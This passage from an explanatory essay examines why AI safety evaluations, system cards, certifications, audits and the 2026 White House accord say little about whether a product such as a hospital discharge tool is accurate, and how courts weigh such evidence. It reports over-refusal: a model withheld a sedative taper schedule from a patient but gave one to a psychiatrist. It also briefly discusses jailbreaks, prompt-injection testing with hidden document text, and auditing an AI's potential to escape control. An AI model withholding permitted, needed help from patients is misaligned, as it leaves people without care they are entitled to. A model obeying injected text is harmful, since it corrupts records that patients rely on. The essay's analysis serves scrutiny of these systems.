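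The scoring rule can make this worse. R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and say whether each one is unsafe. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

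Over-refusal could affect the hospital directly, because a discharge summary goes to both the patient and the family doctor. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) asked models matched medical questions, with one version from a patient and the other from a doctor. In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply of a sedative left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose, Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but declined to give a schedule in all five graded responses. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times.

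Across the models in the comparison, coverage of the steps on which safety training conflicted with medical need was about 13 percentage points lower for patients than for doctors. Coverage of other steps did not differ significantly. A discharge tool that behaved the same way might give the family doctor full instructions but leave some of them out of the patient's copy.

Gringras wrote the scenarios to create this conflict, so the figures don't describe ordinary medical questions. The two versions of each question also differed in wording and some clinical details. When one AI grader found a harmful omission, the other found no harm in about 87% of cases. Both graders still found that patients got less of what they needed than doctors did.

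### Jailbreaks and ordinary answers

People can also make the opposite mistake. A doctor might read in a newspaper that someone has jailbroken the model behind the discharge tool and conclude that the tool's summaries must be full of errors.

A jailbreak is weak evidence of how well the model handles a routine record. In the main group of models that Wang and colleagues studied, the correlation between academic knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was only 0.08. In a larger group of 41 models it was 0.34, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between a general measure of ability and a different measure of safe behaviour. A model that is easy to jailbreak could therefore be very good or very bad at summaries.

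Accuracy can make a model less safe, contrary to what the doctor assumes. If a jailbreak gets a model to produce instructions for a weapon, they are most dangerous when they are correct, because an attacker has less use for instructions that get the chemistry wrong.

Red teaming is more relevant to accuracy when the failures are wrong answers to realistic questions. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which physicians put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots and judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Patients might act on such answers, so they are good evidence that the chatbots could give harmful advice. Like other red teaming, though, the study doesn't estimate how often patients would get such answers in routine use.

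The doctor should also take a jailbreak seriously if the same trick could reach the discharge tool through prompt injection. If the reported attack used hidden text in a document, the hospital should try it on the tool with a dummy patient record and check whether the list of medicines changes.

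## Certification and what regulators ask for

A hospital manager who can't infer the discharge tool's accuracy from safety tests may still hope that an official body has checked it. The vendor's brochure could encourage this hope by mentioning an international certificate, a government institute's tests of the model, or the developer's compliance with a European law. All of these claims could be true even if nobody had ever checked a discharge summary.

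### The parts of a certificate

Hospitals already rely on certificates for other equipment. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, and a hospital can ask to see a certificate that names the exact model of pump and the publicly available standard it met. The firm that issued the certificate didn't make the pump, and an accreditation body has checked that the firm is competent to judge pumps. The certificate also states its scope (the uses it covers) and its expiry date. Until then, the certifier returns periodically to check that nothing important has changed, which is known as surveillance.

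A developer's safety report has few of these parts. The table compares a system card with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard Anthropic's management system met.

| Part | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | An international standard, the same for every company | The developer's own framework and thresholds |
| Object | A company's AI management system | One or more named models, sometimes in several test versions |
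| Body | An outside certifier, normally an accredited one | The developer, with help from some outside testers |
| Scope | The activities named on the certificate | The tests that the developer chose to run and publish |
| Expiry | Normally after three years | None |
| Surveillance | Normally an audit every year | None, though developers sometimes publish corrections |

A system card can be more informative than a certificate, because it gives detailed results, including unflattering ones, while a certificate may be a page or two with no results. But a system card doesn't provide a third party's confirmation that a specified product or process met a specified standard.

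To answer its question with a certificate, the hospital would need one that names the discharge tool, its software version and the model inside it. The standard would have to limit the rate of dangerous errors in summaries, and the certificate's scope would have to include wards like the hospital's. The certificate would also have to lapse when the vendor switched to a new model, which could happen every few months.

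### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. To earn a certificate, a company has to show that it assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, puts somebody in charge of those systems, audits itself, and corrects the problems it finds. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff, and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures.

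A certified company also needs a procedure for testing its AI systems, but the standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's model made ten times as many mistakes as the other's.

The certificate is more useful to the hospital if the vendor holds it. A certified vendor should have somebody responsible for complaints about wrong doses and a way to trace and fix their causes. Anthropic's certificate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't assure the hospital that the vendor has either. The hospital should also read the scope of the vendor's certificate, since a company can leave some of its products out.

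Some newer schemes test products as well as procedures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one from the AICPA, which represents American accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is closer to what a buyer needs, although the hospital would still have to ask whether any of the tests used patient records.

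### Testers who decline to certify

The vendor might instead mention that the British government tested the model. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, warned against reading too much into its tests. It wrote in February 2024 that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It also said that it was not a regulator, did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate, and was not responsible for their release decisions.

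The institute said that safety testing was a new science with virtually no established standards of best practice. A certifier needs such a standard to judge a model against. The institute also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results. This makes sense for tests of dangerous capabilities, but a certificate is of little use to buyers who aren't allowed to know its requirements.

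The institute also said that it chose which models to test based on the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities. If a vendor boasts to a hospital that government testers examined its model, the testers may have chosen that model because they thought it might be dangerous.

AISI gave a similar warning later in 2024 in the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its 2026 investigation of Mythos 5, AISI reported what the model did in particular simulations, which is consistent with its 2024 position.

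METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* in 2024 because people were unsure whether it was an auditor or planned to become one. It wrote, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," and described its work on those models as informal pilots and research collaborations.

The confusion is understandable, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 named the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, among the experts who had early access to the model. But according to the card, the centre's testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. They had also signed non-disclosure agreements, so they had no right to tell outsiders what they found, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect the release.

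METR's role has changed a lot since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when those conclusions depended on removed material.

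METR is now much closer to being an auditor than it was in 2024. But the November assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research, so a vendor who wrote "assessed by METR" in a brochure for hospitals would worsen the existing confusion between safety tests and proof of reliability.

### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for the developer of a powerful model and the vendor of a high-risk product. A general-purpose model, like the one inside the discharge tool, can do many kinds of task. Some are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread widely across the EU. A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

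Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by red teaming, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. System cards cover much the same material.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, cover accuracy. In Mukundan and colleagues' summary, Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and data, including the assumptions people make about what their data measure. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

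Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider must also state the level of accuracy, and the measure used, in the instructions. The hospital would find this information much more useful than red-team results.

A developer can fulfil its duties under Article 55 while a vendor's product that uses its model falls short of Article 15. For example, the developer may have tested the model for systemic risks as the law requires, but the vendor's software feeds the model incomplete records. If the product counts as high-risk, the vendor is responsible for its accuracy because the vendor put it on the market. The developer must tell vendors about the model's capabilities and limitations, but the vendor still has to test the product.

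The two sets of duties also start at different times. The developers' duties began to apply in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In December 2026 a vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product runs on a model that complies with the AI Act, even though no one has to comply with Article 15 until a year later.

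Even then, the hospital shouldn't treat compliance as proof that the tool is good enough. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose. Providers of many high-risk systems can also assess their own compliance instead of using an outside body. The discharge tool might not count as high-risk if it only drafts paperwork, but a tool that recommended doses would be more likely to count as a medical device.

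In its voluntary risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats validity and reliability as a foundation of trustworthy AI. According to Mukundan and colleagues, NIST's guidance recommends that organisations write down their assumptions, consult experts in the field, and respond when a system is used outside the conditions in which it was validated. The FDA's draft guidance on drugs likewise ties a model's credibility to a context of use.

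Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to go further and require a "validity case" for each important claim. An institution would have to state the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for it, and the limits of that evidence. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider past decisions. The hospital might claim that the tool's medicine lists are accurate enough for a doctor to sign after a quick read, but a system card would add very little to the validity case for that claim.

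### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the two-page accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

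Each company promised to set up internal controls on its most advanced models, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure models don't break into other systems.

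The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord's outside auditor will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could find that every control works as intended and still not know whether the model gets insulin doses right.

Later descriptions made the audits sound broader. In a report published by The Straits Times as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Reuters wrote that auditors would assess "whether AI systems are working as their designers intended". The designers of a discharge tool intend its summaries to be correct, so a hospital manager who read this could reasonably expect the auditors to check accuracy.

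In December the White House said that each company would bring in an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring a model's safety sounds broader than checking a company's controls. The changes in wording are small and may not have misled any buyer, but they show how easily a narrow check can come to sound like a broad assurance.

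The December statement also set dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

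The standards are internal, so they may differ from company to company. Desai argues that two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who may carry them out, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She also warns that if an audit leaves out major risks, customers might mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so would benefit from stricter rules about who can audit. Her warning about customers is still sound, and it applies to audits by accredited firms too.

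The companies have already interpreted the promise in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. He finds that plausible, but says the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier pledged, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees.

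Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. An accredited certifier with such close ties to a client would have to explain how it stayed impartial. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

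There is a deeper problem than the choice of auditor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" has run ahead of the science. Cotra writes that companies don't make the kind of structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what the numbers mean. The task is also changing, since AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

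In this respect, the discharge tool would be easier to audit than catastrophic risk. Pharmacists can check whether a summary lists the right dose without needing a new science.

### Statements by officials

At the signing, Trump said the accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way" and "really is a form of protection". He was describing promises of future controls and audits, not test results for any particular model. On the same day he launched an AI tool for government services and said it could not "in theory, be hacked into". Reuters noted that he gave no evidence. A public body considering buying a similar tool would need to see a security test before relying on that remark.

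People could more easily mistake federal vetting for official approval. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release. According to Newsday, the vetting concerns national security risks. A developer could truthfully say that its model had been through federal vetting, and a vendor could repeat this to a hospital. But the government might have found that the model would be of little use to a foreign army, which has no bearing on whether it can copy a list of medicines.

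Buyers would also have trouble finding out what the vetting involved. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind the scheme and objected to a confidential process. There may be good reasons to keep some security tests secret, but if the whole framework is secret, buyers can't tell which claims about the model the government has checked.

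### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. In the audits it describes, outside experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards, using information the public can't see. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that already test models, including METR and Apollo Research.

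They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | Could auditors do this in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a small amount of internal information | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the systems' inner workings, test logs, records of incidents, and staff in several departments | Expected by the middle of the year |
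| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management, closely enough to detect deliberate deception | No |

SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra look roughly like AAL-1, while METR's more recent work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2.

Each level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors could, in principle, reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. A hospital manager could easily misread the levels as safety grades, like hotel stars. If the brochure included only the phrase "audited to AAL-3", the manager would know that the audit was thorough but would not know what the auditors had concluded about the safeguards.

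This mistake may be hard to correct because published findings will often be favourable anyway. Auditors and companies cooperate during an audit, and the company may be able to fix problems before the results are published. Buyers could then get used to seeing high levels and good findings together.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which people apply a sound finding about one part of a company to the whole. For example, auditors might find a developer's flagship model well controlled, while the hospital's vendor uses a cheaper model they never examined. Or they might examine the right model before the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together.

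The proposal would supply several parts of certification that system cards lack. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with continuous monitoring. The proposal also calls for an accreditation programme for auditors and an independent body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors.

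These audits could also provide some evidence about reliability. Brundage and colleagues include harm from an "unreliable performance profile" among the risks that auditors should cover, and give false medical information as an example of a harmful failure. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, which might have caught the mistake in OpenAI's HealthBench figures before publication. They would also check that the released model was the one they had audited, which METR could not do with GPT-4.

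The hospital would still have to confirm that the discharge tool uses that model. If the vendor switched to a cheaper one, the developer's audit could remain valid but no longer apply to the hospital's tool.

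## How courts have used testing evidence

Suppose the discharge tool writes 40 units of insulin where the record has 4, and the patient is badly hurt. The family sues, and one side offers the developer's system card as evidence. How much the card can prove depends on what the two sides dispute.

The parties may be arguing about whether the developer did what a reasonable company would do to prevent errors, whether it knew that its model made errors like the one at issue, or whether a particular output is correct.

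A test report can be good evidence of a developer's care and knowledge without showing that a particular answer is accurate. The hallucination rate that OpenAI published for GPT-5 shows that the company measured false answers, which is evidence of care, and that it knew they were common. The rate doesn't show whether GPT-5 gave the right date for a contract, so a lawyer has to check the contract itself.

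Thorough testing can also hurt a developer in court, because a plaintiff can use the results to show that the company knew about its model's failures. In the best-known American case about a chatbot's false statement, the plaintiff tried a similar argument based on the company's warnings rather than its tests.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on SAF's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in sections of the text and got an accurate summary.

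He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only the web address of the complaint. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, couldn't open web pages and said so in its first reply. When he entered the address again, it summarised a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer. When he tried once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who had never been SAF's treasurer. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, adds that ChatGPT supplied the full text of a complaint in this nonexistent case.

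Riehl phoned the head of SAF, who told him the story was made up, and Riehl never published it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same words, and the error did not recur. OpenAI cited this in its favour, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. If each man tried once, two attempts without the error are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 78%.

Walters sued for defamation, which requires a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, allowed the case to continue in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

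### The evidence in OpenAI's brief

The technical evidence in OpenAI's brief comes mostly from an expert report by Christopher Jules White. He wrote that OpenAI "has gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination in ChatGPT" by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then fine-tuning them with human feedback. He also wrote that the company's models "continually top various benchmarks". The brief does not name those benchmarks, and it cites no system card, red-team test or error rate.

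White wrote that every major language model then available to the public, including ChatGPT, could contradict the material it was summarising. He also wrote that nobody could predict and prevent every such error, and that a developer could not feasibly check each answer before the user saw it.

OpenAI's defence relied on ChatGPT being fallible. One heading in the brief reads "ChatGPT Provided Riehl With Obviously Erroneous Information." OpenAI told users in its terms of use to check the output, and warned them under the text box that ChatGPT may give inaccurate information about people. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before. OpenAI argued that nobody in his position could reasonably have taken the story about Walters as fact.

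### The three grounds of the ruling

Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on three grounds, each enough to end the case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length.

She held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that it communicated "actual facts". Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and was asking about a lawsuit newer than the model's training data.

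Cason also held that Walters had not shown fault. Ordinarily he would have had to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, but he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. As evidence against actual malice, Cason cited OpenAI's "substantial efforts" to avoid such errors and to warn users about them. White had called these efforts "industry-leading", and Walters had not rebutted him.

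Finally, Walters could not recover any money. He had conceded that he suffered no actual harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages. Courts sometimes award presumed damages without proof of harm, but because this case involved a matter of public concern, those would have required proof of actual malice.

Cason therefore accepted OpenAI's effort as evidence of care. She made no finding that ChatGPT was accurate, and nobody had asked for one, since both sides agreed that the story about Walters was false. "Industry-leading" compares OpenAI's effort with that of its competitors, whose models all hallucinated too, by White's own account. The phrase does not measure how often that effort succeeded.

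The law firm Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, announced that its client "leads the industry in efforts to reduce the risks of hallucinations". That is a fair account of the evidence, but a retelling could easily drop the reference to "efforts" and turn the sentence into a claim about results, which the court never examined.

### Criticism and defence of the reasoning

Walters had argued that OpenAI's repeated warnings proved it was at fault, because the company knew that ChatGPT invented things and still kept it online. In his brief, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by admitting that it may not be true. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

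Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, a developer would be liable for every false output, no matter how careful it had been, and could not operate a model like ChatGPT. OpenAI had argued that actual malice required someone at the company to have known that this particular statement was probably false, and nobody there had seen it before Riehl did.

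The same distinction would matter for test results. A red-team report that a model sometimes invents lawsuits would show that its developer knew of the general risk, but not that it knew about the story involving Walters. A developer would be in a much weaker position if users had reported the same false story about a person many times and it had done nothing.

The parties also disagreed about whether Riehl believed what he read. OpenAI cited his testimony that he knew at once something was wrong, while Walters cited testimony in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect Walters of doing something wrong. Cason found that a reasonable user with Riehl's experience would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. OpenAI might have had a harder case if Riehl had been a first-time user who ignored the warnings.

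Goldman's blog raises a problem with measuring care against the rest of an industry. OpenAI is so large that it "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Georgia law makes this worse in defamation cases because the profession itself largely sets the standard of care, according to an earlier ruling quoted in OpenAI's brief. If every developer tested too little, comparing them would not reveal it. The blog also points out that hardly anyone could win a case like this if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, though it calls Walters's lawsuit terrible.

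AEI, an American think tank, defends the ruling because it gives developers a reason to disclose their products' problems and to work on reducing false answers. If a court treated every warning as an admission of fault, a company's safest choice might be to give no warnings.

A year later, the lawyer Nataly Tedone wrote on the media-law blog Inforrm that the outcome was hard to dispute on its facts, because one person saw the statement, doubted it, and checked. She expects the reasoning to become harder to apply as people trust AI more and check it less. Courts would then have to decide how much weight to give a warning that users no longer take seriously.

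The ruling also gives limited guidance on how much testing counts as reasonable care, because nobody contested White's evidence. A better-prepared plaintiff could hire an expert to ask which errors OpenAI had measured, how common they were, and which fixes it had considered and rejected. The test results would then matter a great deal and might help the plaintiff more than OpenAI. A trial court's decision doesn't bind judges elsewhere either.

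### The state suits against OpenAI

Later cases more directly raise the question of what developers knew. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

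In *Walters*, OpenAI benefited from having told users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The states are complaining about a different message, that a chatbot will not harm children. A company can leave parents with that impression even if it warns people that the chatbot gets facts wrong.

Safety tests are more relevant here than they were to the story about Walters, because developers do test how their models respond to users in distress. OpenAI could cite good results to argue that it took care, and a state could cite bad ones to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger when it called the product safe. OpenAI could reply that it had published the bad results. For the allegation about medical advice, a court would still need a doctor to read the conversations and judge whether the advice was wrong.

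### Rule 702 and known error rates

Accuracy becomes the main issue when a party wants a judge or jury to believe what an AI system produced. Suppose another patient sues the hospital because a doctor missed a blood clot on a scan. The patient's lawyer ran the scan through an AI tool, which reported a clot, and wants the jury to see the report.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts, so it applies if a radiologist relies on the report when testifying. According to the law firm Proskauer, the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The side offering the expert must show that each condition is more likely than not met.

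Courts judge whether a method is reliable using questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it. Judges can weigh these questions differently from case to case, and no fixed error rate determines whether a method is reliable.

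To give the tool's error rate, the patient's lawyer would need to show how often it misses clots and how often it reports clots that aren't there, on scans like this one. A single accuracy figure could mislead the jury. Suppose 20 scans in 1,000 show a clot, and the tool finds 18 of them but also reports clots in 49 of the 980 healthy scans. It is right about 95% of the time overall, but when it reports a clot, it is wrong nearly three times in four. (The report would be more convincing if the patient already had symptoms of a clot.)

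A developer's safety tests can't supply any of these numbers, and they don't excuse an expert from checking the model's output. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which the court excluded an expert's declaration, drafted with GPT-4o, that cited two nonexistent academic articles. Even perfect red-team results for GPT-4o would not have prevented the exclusion, because anyone who searched for the articles could discover that they didn't exist.

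### Proposed Rule 707

The patient's lawyer might try to avoid Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, by calling a paralegal instead of a radiologist. The paralegal could testify to having uploaded the scan and printed the answer, which isn't expert testimony. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a more alarming example in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

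The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. A court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". The draft exempted readings from simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

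The public could comment until 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would make it harder to use ordinary evidence such as surveillance footage and location data. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need. The Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered AI and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem.

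The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that its text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Setting conditions for using AI output without an expert implies that lawyers may sometimes do so. The committee has tried to address this concern in its revised note on the rule, where it states that the aim is not to encourage parties to choose AI over live experts, and that parties will ordinarily be unable to meet the conditions without an expert.

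The revised draft in the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". A validation test checks a system's outputs against answers known to be right.

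These tests could be especially important for large language models. The note advises judges that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, they should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

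Bellin would prefer to extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them outside court, and courts could use its existing exceptions to sort useful evidence from the rest. The committee thinks hearsay law is probably the wrong tool, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

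### Where Rule 707 stands

Rule 707 is not in force. In May the advisory committee decided against publishing its revised draft for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. The Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, took no action on the rule in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of an October symposium as deciding whether this rule and a draft rule on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to write them.

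Accounts of the rule's prospects differ. Bellin's abstract, posted on 15 October, describes a proposal that "did not survive its public comment period". Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, which implies they have not yet dropped it. The accounts differ partly because there are two drafts. The committee replaced the text it published in 2025 and agreed that the new version would need another round of public comment. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

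Rule 702 still applies to experts in the meantime, and the revised note remains a useful guide to what a careful judge might ask about AI evidence.

### What a system card could add

The note lists several things for judges to consider. Suppose the patient's lawyer in the missed clot case offered a system card for the model inside the scan-reading tool.

| What the judge would consider | What the card could add | What the lawyer would still have to show |
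|---|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the people in the case | A general description of the data | That the data included enough patients like this one |
| Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances | Scores on health benchmarks | How often the tool misreads this kind of scan |
| What records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output | The model versions and settings the developer tested | Which version the tool used, and what happens when someone runs the scan again |
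| Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system and can get access to it | The names and findings of outside testers | That an independent body tested it on scans |
| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why the process works | A broad account of how the developer trained the model | Why the tool reported a clot on this scan |

A judge could most easily go wrong on the row about independent evaluation. A card may truthfully report that respected outside groups spent weeks testing the model, and a judge might count this in the report's favour. But if those groups were testing whether the model would help with biological weapons, their work is no reason to believe what the tool reported about a scan. The judge should catch the mistake at the row on similar circumstances, if they ask what the groups tested.

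The hospital, which wants to keep the report out or persuade the jury to ignore it, could make better use of the card. If the developer found that the model often misreads images, the hospital's lawyer could use that finding to challenge the report. The finding would give the judge a concrete reason to demand a validation study on scans, though it would not prove the report wrong. The lawyer offering the report has the harder job, because good results on other tasks don't establish that the model can read this scan.

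Hearsay rules could widen this difference, because a system card is an out-of-court statement. A plaintiff suing the developer can generally use it as the company's own words. The patient's lawyer would be offering someone else's document to prove that its contents are true, and would probably need an expert who could justify relying on it.

Accounts differ on how often parties offer AI output in court without an expert. In testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing, a witness reported finding no case in which a party had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without one. Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because AI evidence also includes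 older, non-generative tools such as facial recognition.

In *Walters*, OpenAI offered no safety tests and the judge made no finding that ChatGPT was accurate, so the case isn't an example of a court mistaking safety tests for proof of accuracy. The danger of that mistake is greater when nobody knows the right answer and the AI's output is meant to supply it. Riehl could find out the truth about Walters with a phone call, but a jury looking at the scan might have only the tool's report and a lawyer's assurance that the model had been carefully tested.

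## How vendors and buyers use safety claims

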